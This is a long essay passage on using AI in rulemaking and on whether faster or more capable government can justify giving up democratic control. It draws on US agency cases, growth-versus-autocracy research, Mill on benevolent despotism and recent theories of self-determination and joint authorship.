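DOGE pitched a tool called SweetREX to the housing department the same summer. The software would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, lawyers would review the recommendations, and staff would make the final decision. But under the instructions, "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case" and anyone who disagreed should enter a reason in a spreadsheet, so silence counted as agreement, as in Robodebt. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a person familiar with the documents could not tell whether the department had rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation, and said that the official register of rules would not show it either.

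In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the U.S. Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's language model, Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a proposal could be ready for White House review in 30 days. He also said, "We want good enough." The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

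These plans are more ambitious than most of what agencies have done so far. Two senior technology officials doubted the transport department's claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it marketing. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that many of the Environmental Protection Agency's current uses were routine, such as scheduling and comparing documents. By August 2026 the transport department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were also using or testing AI to sort public comments on their proposals.

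### What each step of a federal rule is for

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how agencies normally make rules. Suppose the transport department wants to let railways inspect brakes half as often on trains carrying toxic chemicals.

Software can search existing rules for conflicts and quickly write a first draft. But drafting involves choices, such as which chemicals count as toxic and whether "half as often" refers to days or to miles. An official who writes the text has to notice these choices, while one who corrects a finished draft may not. The department first publishes a regulation as a proposal, and the public then mostly argues about the options it can see there. At the department's demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposal but, one employee recalled, lacked the text of the regulation itself.

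Next, anyone may comment. AI can group identical letters and sort the rest by subject, which saves a lot of work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also uses it to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). This is a strange thing to measure, because the comment process isn't a vote. A form letter against the brake rule might draw 40,000 signatures, while one mechanic writes that a certain valve freezes in winter and that the longer interval would miss it. A tally would count her as one opponent among 40,001, but hers may be the only comment the department has to answer in detail. Software could find her letter faster than tired staff would if officials set it to look for new facts instead of opinions.

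DOGE's figures suggest that it did not expect anyone to read the comments closely. It estimated that SweetREX could review more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, compared with about 36 hours for people, which would give people about 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about comment review were "wildly incorrect". The 36-hour baseline for the claimed saving is therefore doubtful.

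The agency must then publish the final rule with its reasons and answer the significant objections. The reasons appear in a preamble, which a language model can write in minutes. The presenter at the transport department's demonstration reportedly described most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". If officials treat preambles that way, citizens lose both an explanation and a check on the decision itself. An official who has to justify fewer brake inspections may drop the idea if he can't think of a good argument. A language model can always supply some argument, so the official may never discover that there wasn't a good one.

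Finally, people harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down. Judges ask whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and gave a rational explanation. The same test applies to repeals. In 1981 the transport department repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held the repeal unlawful, partly because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone. AI could help both sides search the record of such a case. But judges will mainly be testing the quality of the writing if they accept fluent reasons without asking whether officials weighed the evidence.

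A recent case about grants suggests that courts may look further than that. DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT whether projects funded by the National Endowment for the Humanities related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and used its answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. The government later tried to distance itself from the answers. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) explains that a federal court rejected this in May 2026 because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The record of the exchange also made the government's discriminatory motive unusually easy to prove. Using a machine can therefore leave better evidence of how officials decided than a private conversation would, if someone can obtain the record.

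An agency can also skip public comment if it has good cause. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use this exception, where the law allows, to repeal rules they consider unlawful. The exception matters more when software lists thousands of such rules, because without public comment a lawsuit may be the only way to force the agency to defend its choice.

Supporters of faster repeal can argue on democratic grounds that voters elected a president who promised to cut regulation, and that years of procedure let unelected officials and litigants obstruct him. Delay can lead to deaths when the new rule would make trains safer. Both points are fair, but voters also elected the Congress that wrote the statutes on which the rules are based. The courts let a new president change policy if there is an adequate reason. An administration with a good case for longer brake intervals can still win,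 and AI could help it assemble the evidence sooner.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

These steps reflect what philosophers call publicity, the idea that public power must rest on reasons citizens can examine. In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2022) apply this idea to machine learning. Under the theory they use, a decision by an official or a judge is democratically legitimate only if it serves the democratic lawmaker's ends, rests on reasons that fit those ends, and leaves those reasons open to the public. An opaque machine-learning system may serve the lawmaker's ends very accurately, but accuracy helps meet only the first condition. They don't reject every use of such systems, but ask whether the system replaces decisions that used to rest on accessible reasons and whether the institutions around it still require someone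 to give reasons.

Lazar applies a similar requirement to all power. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, he argues that the right people must exercise power by the right procedures, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether they do. People in power therefore have to explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them, to the whole community and not just to the people affected. On this view, a detailed answer to the railways would not be enough to justify the brake rule. People who live beside the track and voters elsewhere must also be able to find out who chose the new interval and how.

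Language models complicate the argument because they can write reasons for a rule as easily as the rule itself. A bail model gives a judge a number, whereas Gemini can write 50 pages on why the longer interval is safe. Those pages may have nothing to do with why the department chose it. One practical test is whether the official who signs the rule could defend it at a hearing without consulting the model again. If she could, she has made the reasons her own, and it matters little that a model wrote them.

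Her state of mind matters even when the published reasons seem good, because they may turn out to be wrong. If the department really relied on a study showing that brakes last longer than they used to, the mechanic can change the outcome by showing that the study left out winter. But if the department cited the study without relying on it, refuting it changes nothing, and the department can quickly get another reason from the model.

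### Human opacity and help for citizens

Human lawmaking often fails this test too. Legislators vote on bills hundreds of pages long that few of them have read, lobbyists supply some of the wording, and agency lawyers may write a preamble after their superiors have made the decision. Defenders of AI drafting can reasonably ask critics to compare it with this practice rather than with an ideal parliament. Danaher answers that existing opacity is no excuse for more. He is right, but this doesn't show that AI will add to it.

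AI might even increase democratic control for people without lawyers. According to Pinsent Masons, the Emirati white paper envisages a system that would let people ask which laws apply to their situation and would find gaps and contradictions that are hard to spot by ordinary means. A similar tool in the United States could compare a 300-page proposal with the rule it replaces and tell the mechanic which paragraph affects her valve. At present, companies with lawyers can do this far more easily than she can.

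How much it helps depends on how many rules the government produces. Zerzan told colleagues that the department was "flooding the zone". If an agency can draft ten times as many rules, citizens will need ten times as much help to keep up, and they still have to decide what they think. Machines can also flood the government with comments. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake, and language models make fake comments easier to write and harder to detect. A transport department official predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". In rule-making, that could mean that one program summarises objections written by another and no official learns anything about the subject of the rule.

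This gives citizens a reason to oppose a general promise of speed while accepting AI at particular steps. They lose nothing when software searches old rules for conflicts, but they do lose something when officials have less time to read and answer objections, unless the software makes those officials better at doing so.

### What the Emirati case can show

The Emirates had little electoral control to give up. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the president. Half the members of the Federal National Council are appointed, and the other half are chosen in elections open only to citizens the rulers have selected. The council can debate and amend federal bills, but the rulers can enact a law without its consent. Most residents are foreigners, who cannot vote.

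If the new system cuts lawmaking time by 70% and the laws improve, that will be good evidence that AI can help a well-funded administration write laws, but not that such gains outweigh a loss of self-rule. Residents' satisfaction wouldn't show this either, since nobody offered them a choice between faster laws and a share in making them.

The Emirati case bears more directly on the claim that governments need pressure from citizens to keep delivering benefits. The system is supposed to draw on public opinion and measure each law's effects as they happen. If it regularly led the Cabinet to correct bad laws without any threat from voters, that would weaken the claim. But the Cabinet would control the measurements and decide whether to act on them. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued even though the department had its own evidence of error, and the Emirates restrict the press and public criticism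 much more than Australia does. If few mistakes were reported, outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether the system had found few or people were unable to report them.

Residents might still gain some protection. Al Bayan reports that Al Hammadi, using the example of an AI agent that issues trade licences, said applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision. If the government keeps that promise, a shopkeeper could depend less on a clerk's goodwill than she does now. She could contest the refusal of her licence, but she would have no say over the licensing law or the measures the system uses to evaluate it.

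The government has invited other countries to work with it on this kind of lawmaking. If a democracy did so, some of the time it saved could come out of parliamentary debate on the bill, a loss that the Emirates largely avoid.

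## Growth without democracy: Singapore, China and the economic record

The best-known argument for government without competitive elections is that it produces faster growth. Singapore went from a poor port to one of the world's richest countries while a single party won every election, and China's economy grew by about 9% a year for three decades after 1978. If growth like this depends on that kind of government, citizens have to choose between prosperity and control over their government.

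### Lee's claim and Sen's answer

Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, thought poor countries do face this choice. In a speech in Tokyo, *Democracy and Human Rights for the World* (Lee 1992), he argued that a country must develop first and that democracy "may follow". He thought development took stability and discipline, which most elected governments in new states had failed to provide. He pointed out that Britain and the United States gave every adult the vote only after they had grown rich. In Pakistan and the Philippines, he said, landlords controlled the peasants' votes, filled the legislatures, and blocked land reform and schooling. He judged a government by whether it was honest and effective and looked after its people. By his own account in Philstar, he told a business conference in Manila the same month that a developing country needs "discipline more than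 democracy". Gardels, in *The Sage of Singapore*, calls Lee's soft-authoritarian capitalism the template for Deng Xiaoping's reforms in China.

Amartya Sen gave the standard reply in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), which objects that Lee's evidence is selective. Singapore and China grew quickly, but so did Botswana, a democracy with one of the best growth records in the world. Sen adds that economists broadly agree on what East Asia did right. Its governments opened their economies to competition and world markets, taught people to read, reformed land ownership and encouraged investment and exports, and none of this requires one-party rule. Lee could answer that his example of the landlords shows why elected governments often fail to adopt such policies. Sen's list shows that democracies can adopt them, but finding out whether they do requires comparing many countries.

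*Development as Freedom* (Sen 2000) also argues that political freedom is part of development. If a government forbids a rich woman to speak in public, she lacks something she has reason to value, so her country is less developed than its income suggests. This argument changes the measure of success, but it does not show how much income a poor country would gain or lose by holding elections. A follower of Lee could accept it and still want to feed people before giving them political freedom.

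Sen's third argument is that people can warn governments of disasters when politics is free. Nearly 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958–61, and the policies responsible continued for three years because no opposition party or free newspaper could criticize them. When a financial crisis hit Indonesia in the late 1990s, people who lost their livelihoods could not make the government listen. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) disputes Sen's claim that democracies prevent famines, using the case of Bihar in democratic India in 1966–67. Even if Bihar is an exception, the disaster there was far smaller than China's. Average growth rates can hide such loss of life, because an economy may make up lost output within a few years.

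### What happens to incomes after a country democratises

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) is the most influential attempt to test democracy's effect on growth across many countries instead of relying on examples. It covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it by the paper's measure.

Democracies are richer on average, but they may have been richer before they became democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked at changes within each country and removed the effects of good and bad years worldwide. They also controlled for each country's GDP in the previous four years, because autocracies often fall after an economic crisis, and economies tend to recover from crises anyway. *Inference in Unbalanced Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020) explains that if an analysis ignores these slumps,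 the recovery can look like an effect of democracy.

In the researchers' preferred calculation, GDP per head was about 17% higher 25 years after a lasting move to democracy than it would otherwise have been, with a margin of error from about 6% to 27%. They also compared countries whose GDP had recently followed a similar path, and in a separate calculation used the waves of democratisation that spread through whole regions. These two methods gave gains of 20–25%. The researchers summarise the gain as about 20% over 25 years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points a year, which would raise a country's annual growth from 2% to about 2.7%.

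The study also found that the effect of democracy did not depend on how rich a country was at the start, which counts against Lee's view that poor countries should wait to democratize. The effect was larger where more people had been to secondary school, which gives some support to his emphasis on education.

### How long the gain lasts

Most of the dispute about this estimate concerns its size, which depends on a simple formula:

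long-run effect = immediate effect ÷ (1 − persistence)

Persistence is roughly the share of one year's gain that a country still has the next year. If persistence is high, small yearly gains add up.

| Version of the estimate | Immediate effect on GDP per head | Persistence | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.79% | 0.963 | 21.2% |
| With a separate growth trend for each country | 0.91% | 0.85 | 6.1% |

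The second version includes a separate trend for each country, in case some were already growing faster for reasons unrelated to democracy. The immediate effect is slightly larger, but it fades much sooner, and over two-thirds of the long-run gain disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues report this result in a footnote. It is hard to say which version is better. Without the trends, the estimated effect of democracy may include growth that would have happened anyway. But if democracy raises incomes slowly over decades, the trends may absorb part of that effect.

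Later work has run into the same difficulty. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) lets GDP behave differently in different countries and finds a very similar immediate effect but a smaller long-run one. Eberhardt, in a comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, shows that dropping a small number of observations can change the original results. His own method gives a positive long-run effect about half as large. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) applies six versions of the calculation and gets long-run effects of 16% to 26%. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) studies a single country, Benin, and estimates that it would have done much worse if it had not democratised in the early 1990s, though a single country, whether Benin or Singapore, can't settle the matter.

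The main result in the other direction is from *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021), which finds that democracy has slowed growth since 2001. It compares countries using old sources of political difference, such as how many European settlers died in each colony. This method works only if these factors influenced which countries became democratic but do not otherwise affect growth today. That is doubtful, because places that were deadly for settlers may still differ from others in disease, schooling and property law. The period also includes China's boom and a financial crisis that began in rich democracies. The study is a good reason not to assume that democracy always raises growth, but it is weak evidence that a particular country would grow faster by abandoning elections.

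### Exaggerated figures and unpredictable rulers

All these studies use official figures, which autocrats have a reason to inflate. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked the figures against satellite measurements of light at night. Economic activity produces light, and a statistics office cannot alter what a satellite records. If all governments reported honestly, a given increase in light should go with about the same reported growth everywhere. Autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in light, and Martinez estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, which covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, gives the example of an autocracy reporting true growth of 2% as 2.7%.

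The gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate and fewer constraints on doing so. This pattern fits inflated figures better than it fits the alternative explanation, that autocracies have economies that produce less light. Researchers who let the link between light and GDP vary by country find less exaggeration, so 35% may be too high.

In the institute's example, the exaggeration is as large as the yearly gain Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to democracy. If a country stops inflating its figures when it democratises, the official record will understate democracy's effect on growth. Exaggeration may also explain part of the autocracies' apparent lead since 2001. China's rise was still real, because even if its reported growth of 9% were 35% too high, the true rate would be nearly 7%.

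Lee's defenders have a better answer to the averages, which is that they want to copy Singapore, not the average autocracy. But results vary much more without democracy. The economists Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found that both the best and the worst growth records are more common among autocracies. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. In autocracies, a leader's death tended to change the country's growth, for better or worse, while in democracies they detected no such change. China has had both extremes of growth under the same party. A people that gives up elections in the hope of getting another Lee therefore takes a large risk on who rules next, and also gives up the peaceful way of removing a bad ruler.

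### Whether AI could inform a central ruler

Some people think that AI will make autocracies more reliable, because many of their failures came from ignorance. A planner who abolishes markets loses the information in prices, and a ruler who abolishes elections and newspapers stops hearing complaints. Frightened subordinates make this worse by sending false reports. During the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to China's famine, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state used those reports to take grain from starving villages. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party secretary and later China's premier, reportedly told American diplomats that GDP figures were "for reference only" and that he looked at electricity use instead.

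AI could combine payments, satellite images, medical records and traffic data without relying on officials' reports. Such a system might detect a failing harvest within days. The ruler could then act quickly, as Lee wanted, but with better information. In the 1960s the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov hoped to run the planned economy through a nationwide computer network, but he had nothing like today's data. Martinez's study supports part of the argument, because if satellites can expose a government that exaggerates, the government can use them to expose provinces that do the same.

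The classic objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a customer would accept a later delivery. Prices let people act on such facts without anyone having to collect them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users save tin without needing to know why it is scarce.

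The stronger part of Hayek's case is that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Better machines would steadily make scattered facts easier to collect, but nobody can look up how much customers will pay for a product that no firm has yet offered. A firm finds out by risking its money, and its rivals learn from the result. An AI trained on past purchases may predict demand for familiar goods very well and still fail to predict demand for a new one. People also change their behaviour when they know the ruler is watching, and hide what could be used against them.

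Sen's work suggests that politics is similar. He argues that people partly work out what they need by discussing it. In the Indian state of Kerala, public debate about the burdens of large families helped bring the fertility rate down without coercion to 1.7 children per woman, below China's 1.9. A machine that planned from what Keralan families wanted before this debate would have planned for more children than they went on to have.

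Neither argument shows that a central ruler must fail. Hayek's argument mainly supports markets, and both Singapore and China after its reforms used markets while keeping political power from voters. Hayek told a Chilean newspaper in 1981 that he would prefer a liberal dictator to a democracy without liberalism. A very capable AI might also run small experiments to discover what people want, much as firms do. But people would have to be free to respond honestly and the ruler would need a reason to act on bad news, and better information would not provide either of these.

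### Surveillance and innovation in China

The best evidence on what AI already does for an autocracy concerns political control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China by matching records of local unrest with police purchases and with new software from the firms that won the contracts. The data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

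After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras. Where police had bought more of the AI, they later hired fewer new officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, since some conditions make protests more likely whatever people's grievances. The same conditions led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the AI. AI bought by other public bodies made no such difference, which suggests that the policing was responsible.

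The contracts also helped the firms. Within two years of its first contract from police in an area with high unrest, a firm was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts lost out. They conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because AI strengthens the regime and the regime buys more AI.

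This weakens the old view that autocrats must fear new technology, but it is not evidence that autocracy makes a country richer. Beraja and colleagues counted software products, most of them modest improvements, and did not estimate the effect on national income. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability or that repression is the main source of its success in AI. They also note that American military research helped to create the internet, so a democracy can also stimulate innovation by buying technology.

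The cameras also did not solve the ruler's information problem. Police can use facial recognition to identify who came to a protest about unpaid wages, but not to find out whether the employer owes the money. If the cameras then deter people from protesting, the government loses one of its few signals that something is wrong.

The study also makes Lee's sequence look riskier. He said that democracy may follow development, and in South Korea and Taiwan it did, after large protests and years of organised opposition. If growth now pays for technology that stops such movements early, people who agree to wait for democracy may be unable to demand it later.

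### What the record can and cannot settle

On this evidence, a country has little reason to give up democracy for growth. In most of the estimates above, democracy raises incomes, though the size of the effect varies. Even if the true effect were zero, as Sen thought plausible in 1999, giving up democracy would bring no economic gain on average.

This evidence cannot settle what a far more capable machine could achieve. The autocracies in these studies relied on human rulers and officials, and a machine that planned much better might break the pattern. But the democracies had no such machine either, and an elected government could use one to forecast harvests or plan ports, just as the city with the decision box could take its advice on speed limits. The case for giving up control would then depend on how much extra growth the machine could deliver only if voters were unable to overrule it.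 No existing data measure that difference, and even if it proved large, people would still have to decide whether they may exchange liberty for growth.

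## The good despot and the well-run colony: what is missing when others rule well

The growth record is a reason not to exchange democracy for an average autocrat, but it doesn't rule out a ruler who was certain to govern well. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill thought the English were badly mistaken in their old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a country could be sure of a good despot. He argued that something would be missing even if the despot governed perfectly.

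### Mill's perfect despot

Mill grants, for the sake of argument, a despot who makes good laws, reforms bad ones, appoints the best people and taxes as lightly and fairly as circumstances allow. He points out that this assumes a great deal, since the despot would need to know what was happening in every branch of government in every district. But he sets this difficulty aside and asks what would become of the people, who would live "without any potential voice in their own destiny".

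Mill answers that few people think hard about a question unless their thinking might have some practical effect. Under a despot, an ordinary person's views on public affairs have none. Anyone may make suggestions, but only people with an established reputation can expect the government to hear them. Most people therefore stop thinking about public affairs, or know them only as someone who has never held a tool knows carpentry. Mill thinks their sympathies also shrink, because people come to care about their country by doing things for it. They still run their businesses and look after their families, but they turn to private comfort, and the nation declines. He even thinks that a good despot does more harm than a bad one in a country that is at all advanced, because mild rule leaves people without the spirit to resist the next ruler.

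A wise despot could try to prevent this by allowing a free press, letting towns run their own affairs and consulting elected councils, while keeping the final say on laws and taxes. Mill admits this would remove much of the harm. But people who are free to form opinions will sooner or later disagree with the ruler. If he gives way to the majority, he becomes a constitutional king. If he refuses, he must either silence his critics or face a lasting conflict that Mill expects him to lose.

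### Character and rights

Mill's claim about character is a prediction, which researchers could test by examining whether people become less informed, active and public-spirited when they lose their say in government. Mill's own examples give some reason to doubt it. He mentions that Jesuits educated the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century, who thought a great deal about politics while living under an absolute monarchy. Democracy may not teach citizens much either. Lovett and Zuehl (2022) point out in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* that many political scientists think most citizens know little about politics and bend the evidence to favour their own party. Serving on a jury or a town council may develop the abilities Mill had in mind, but a despot could allow both.

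Mill separately claims that people's rights and interests are secure only when they are able to stand up for them and used to doing so. This is one of his reasons for concluding, in the chapter *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government*, that everyone should ultimately share in the sovereign power. The claim is also partly factual, and Robodebt supports it. But the factual part is no argument against a despot who never neglects anyone.

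The remaining point is about status. Even under the most liberal despot, people would hold their freedom "on sufferance", as a concession that the ruler could withdraw at any moment. This is true however well the ruler behaves, because it depends on what the ruler has the power to do. Later philosophers developed this idea into the ideal of non-domination.

### Mill's defence of British rule in India

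Mill spent most of his working life at the East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain until 1858. *Mill on India*, an introduction to his writings for the Company, describes the puzzle of how to connect the official who prepared its despatches with the philosopher of liberty.

In a later chapter of the *Considerations*, Mill divided Britain's larger possessions into those ready for representative government, such as Canada and Australia, and those far from ready, such as India. He approved of the British policy of granting self-government to colonies "of European race". He thought foreign despotism was legitimate in India if it did more than any other government to help the people reach a higher stage of civilisation. A good native despot was a rare accident, in his view, but a more advanced country ought to be able to supply good rulers constantly.

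He did not trust the British public or its ministers with this task. They knew almost nothing about India and listened mainly to English settlers, who in his view needed restraining more than anyone. He wanted a permanent body of trained officials, like the Company, to govern India, while the British government kept only a veto and a right to inspect. Like most advocates of government by experts, he argued that such officials would know their subject, owe nothing to any party and have no duty except to the people they ruled.

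This defence weakens both of Mill's claims. If absolute rule makes people passive, it should do so in India too. Mill could answer that some peoples first need training that only a despot can give. But he wanted to reserve the higher posts for men sent from Britain in their youth, which would give Indians little chance to practise governing.

The conflict with his claim about rights and interests is sharper. Mill writes in the same chapter that responsibility to the governed is the greatest security for good government, and that responsibility to anyone else is as likely to do harm as good. Indians had no such security, and Mill accepts that really good government is impossible under these conditions. Yet he credits the Company's system with constant improvement in prosperity and administration. But a famine in Bengal killed at least a million people around 1770, while the Company kept collecting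 taxes. Another killed two to three million in 1943, under the officials who had replaced the Company.

Mill also has no good answer to who decides when a people is ready for self-government. He thinks real education makes people want control over their own actions, so an Indian demand for it would have been a sign that British rule had worked. But the British would have judged whether the demand was premature. By his own account, foreign rulers struggle to understand how things look to the people they govern and tend to trust whoever flatters them.

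Mill does not quite contradict himself, because he judges governments largely by how they improve people. But if that were the only standard, colonial subjects would have no complaint against rulers who improved them faster than self-government could.

### What the subjects of a well-run colony can object to

Suppose a foreign power protects everyone's basic rights and provides honest courts and good hospitals. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, uses this case to examine what people value in self-government. She notes that late colonial governments claimed to rule for their subjects' benefit. From 1919, the League of Nations required some of them to report annually on how they did this.

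Chan and Bagg, in *The irrelevance of benevolence*, argue that imagining a kind coloniser draws attention away from the violence of real ones and concedes too much to people who deny it. It also implies that those who resisted colonial rule because of poverty, dispossession or repression had missed what was really wrong with it. This is a fair warning about history. Stilz herself describes how officials in King Leopold's Congo held families hostage until the men brought in enough rubber, which can be condemned without a theory of self-rule. But a government that offers better services in exchange for control is promising benevolence, and people cannot judge the offer without asking what they would lose if the government kept its promise.

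Stilz's answer starts from the idea that people both benefit from institutions, as "takers", and want to shape them, as "makers". The subjects of the well-run colony have no complaint as takers, so their objection must come from their interest as makers.

People under colonial rule may lack more than the vote. Stilz imagines that France overthrows Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, annexes Libya and gives every Libyan the same rights as other French citizens. Libyans would have more democratic rights than before, yet many would still want their own country. A referendum across France and Libya together wouldn't help, because French voters could approve the annexation by themselves. Ireland was in a similar position from 1801 to 1922, when it elected members to the parliament in London.

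She then explains what these people lack. A state keeps going because millions of people obey its laws, pay their taxes and cooperate with its officials. When they do so willingly, each sees this as a part in something they are doing together, and the state is their common creation. On her view, a state's claim to rule a population depends on two conditions:

1. It protects basic rights, including personal security, subsistence and the freedom to form and express political opinions.
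2. A wide majority actually affirms their political cooperation, without fear or indoctrination.

The well-run colony satisfies the first condition but not the second. Affirmation can come later. Stilz thinks it did in Hawaii, which the United States annexed in 1898 and whose voters overwhelmingly supported statehood in the 1950s. Her view doesn't require each person to consent, and it allows for ordinary disagreement. She often disagrees with her university colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled their decision, even to appoint the candidate she preferred.

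Some people do not care about this. Stilz quotes a remark attributed to Albert Einstein comparing allegiance to a government to dealing with a life insurance company. Someone with this attitude would lose nothing if an equally just coloniser took over. Stilz thinks most people would protest strongly, but she accepts that this is an empirical question and that the case against a reformed empire would be much weaker if she were wrong.

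The political philosopher David Miller objects that Kantian theories of self-determination, including Stilz's, tacitly rely on the political identities they are meant to do without. Libya shows why this objection is serious. Gaddafi's subjects had little experience of willing cooperation, so their wish for a separate state seems to depend partly on thinking of themselves as Libyans. Stilz can reply that such an identity need not be cultural, since Belgians, Indians and Canadians each share a state without sharing one culture. This is a good reply, but it still relies partly on a sense of political belonging.

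Stilz thinks people can affirm their state without full democracy, as long as they can form and express dissenting views. So a people could, in principle, affirm a system in which software made most of the decisions. Stilz explains what is wrong with imposing such a system, but says much less about what people might lose by choosing it.

### Laws as joint work

Lovett and Zuehl imagine a reliable deity who creates an algorithm that produces perfectly just laws from a society's current conditions. Everyone is equally powerless under it. Sparks and Jayaram share the view that only an agent with a will can dominate or coerce people, and on that view the algorithm does neither. Lovett and Zuehl still think a society that replaced its legislature with the algorithm would lose an important democratic value. They identify this value as a form of autonomy, in the sense of being the author of one's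 own life.

To be the author of something, a person must help cause it. If your parents choose your career and you happen to like it, your life matches your wishes, but you did not make it so. For decisions that people share, Lovett and Zuehl rely on the idea of a joint intention, which a group has when three conditions are met:

1. Each member aims for the group to do something together.
2. Each has a plan for contributing, and the plans are compatible.
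3. Most would carry out their part only if they thought enough others would do theirs.

Two people who share a house might agree to paint it blue, with one painting the front and back and the other the sides. Neither would start without the other. They are joint authors of the result, although neither controlled it alone. Lovett and Zuehl suggest that Americans who voted for Franklin Roosevelt in order to create a public pension system together could likewise be joint authors of the Social Security Act of 1935.

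Joint authors of a policy need acceptable alternatives and the ability to coordinate on one of them, so sharing a goal with the people in charge is not enough. Many American privates in 1944 wanted to liberate France as much as their generals did, but they could not have chosen to invade somewhere else, because the army would have punished anyone who tried to organise it. Likewise, even a popular dictator's subjects are not authors of the policies they like, because those policies do not depend on them.

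### One vote among millions

The main objection to this account is that a citizen of a large democracy does not control the laws either. If a million other people voted and each were equally likely to choose either side, the chance of a tie that one more vote could break would be about 1 in 1,250. If each had a 51% chance of choosing one particular side, the chance of a tie would be practically zero. A citizen therefore almost always gets the same government whether or not she votes, just as a colonial subject gets the same laws whatever she does. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, among others, concludes that a say in a collective decision does not give a person the kind of control that makes someone the author of her private life.

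One reply is that people can cause a result without being able to change it alone. If five friends choose a restaurant by four votes to one, no single vote was decisive, but the four in the majority still helped to choose. Lovett and Zuehl are right about this, but their point does not yet distinguish the citizen from the colonial subject, whose taxes and obedience also help to keep a government going. The difference must be that the citizen's political choices help to determine what the laws are.

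Their reply about control is stronger. They accept that no single citizen controls the laws but deny that joint authors need to. A violinist helps perform a symphony without controlling it. Joint authorship depends on how much the shared intention contributed to the result, and a shared intention may have a great effect because millions of people hold it. A million citizens who agree that a tax is unjust can, if they are a majority, elect a government to repeal it, while a million colonial subjects who agree must wait for the governor to change his mind.

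A sceptic can object that if joint authorship were as good as individual authorship, people should not mind if the whole country voted on whom they married. Lovett and Zuehl answer that you would often lose such a vote, and even when you won, you would get your way only because others happened to agree. They conclude that individual authorship is better where people can have it. But everyone in a country lives under the same tax law, so the most they can all have is joint authorship of it.

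Defenders of this reply accept that people who lose a vote are not authors of the policy they opposed. They may still have helped to make older laws, or share broader aims with the winners. People who disagree about whether Britain's health service should get £190 billion or £200 billion can be joint authors of its existence. But a group that always loses has little of this good. Irish members were a minority in the parliament in London throughout the union, and on matters that divided them from the rest, their voters were often closer to the position of a colony than their right to vote suggested.

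Another difficulty is that many voters may lack the intentions this account requires. Few Americans in 1932 could have known what the 1935 act would contain. Lovett argued in a 2020 article that citizens cannot enjoy democratic autonomy if they are as ignorant, irrational and easily influenced as many political scientists believe. Real democracies therefore provide less of this good than they would in theory, and how much they provide depends on how well citizens understand what they are voting for.

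Kolodny can also explain what is wrong with a colony without mentioning authorship. He values democracy because it prevents some people from standing above others, as colonial rulers plainly do. Only a case without rulers, such as the deity's algorithm, can separate the two explanations. Lovett and Zuehl acknowledge that some philosophers find that case too fantastic to judge, so they offer a more familiar one, a constitution written by people long dead and very hard to amend. No living person rules through it, but many people think it limits self-government. Kolodny replies that such constitutions are bad only when they have bad effects. Anyone who would object to a rigid constitution even if it worked well has reason to side with Lovett and Zuehl.

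The objection therefore refutes the idea that each voter governs, but not the idea that voters govern together. A citizen and a colonial subject may be equally powerless alone, but only the citizen belongs to a group that can change the law if its members agree to.

### An algorithm that grants every wish

The deity's algorithm makes just laws whether or not people want them. Suppose a second algorithm makes the laws residents want, without holding a vote. It always infers their wishes correctly from surveys, messages and purchases, and it changes the law when those wishes change.

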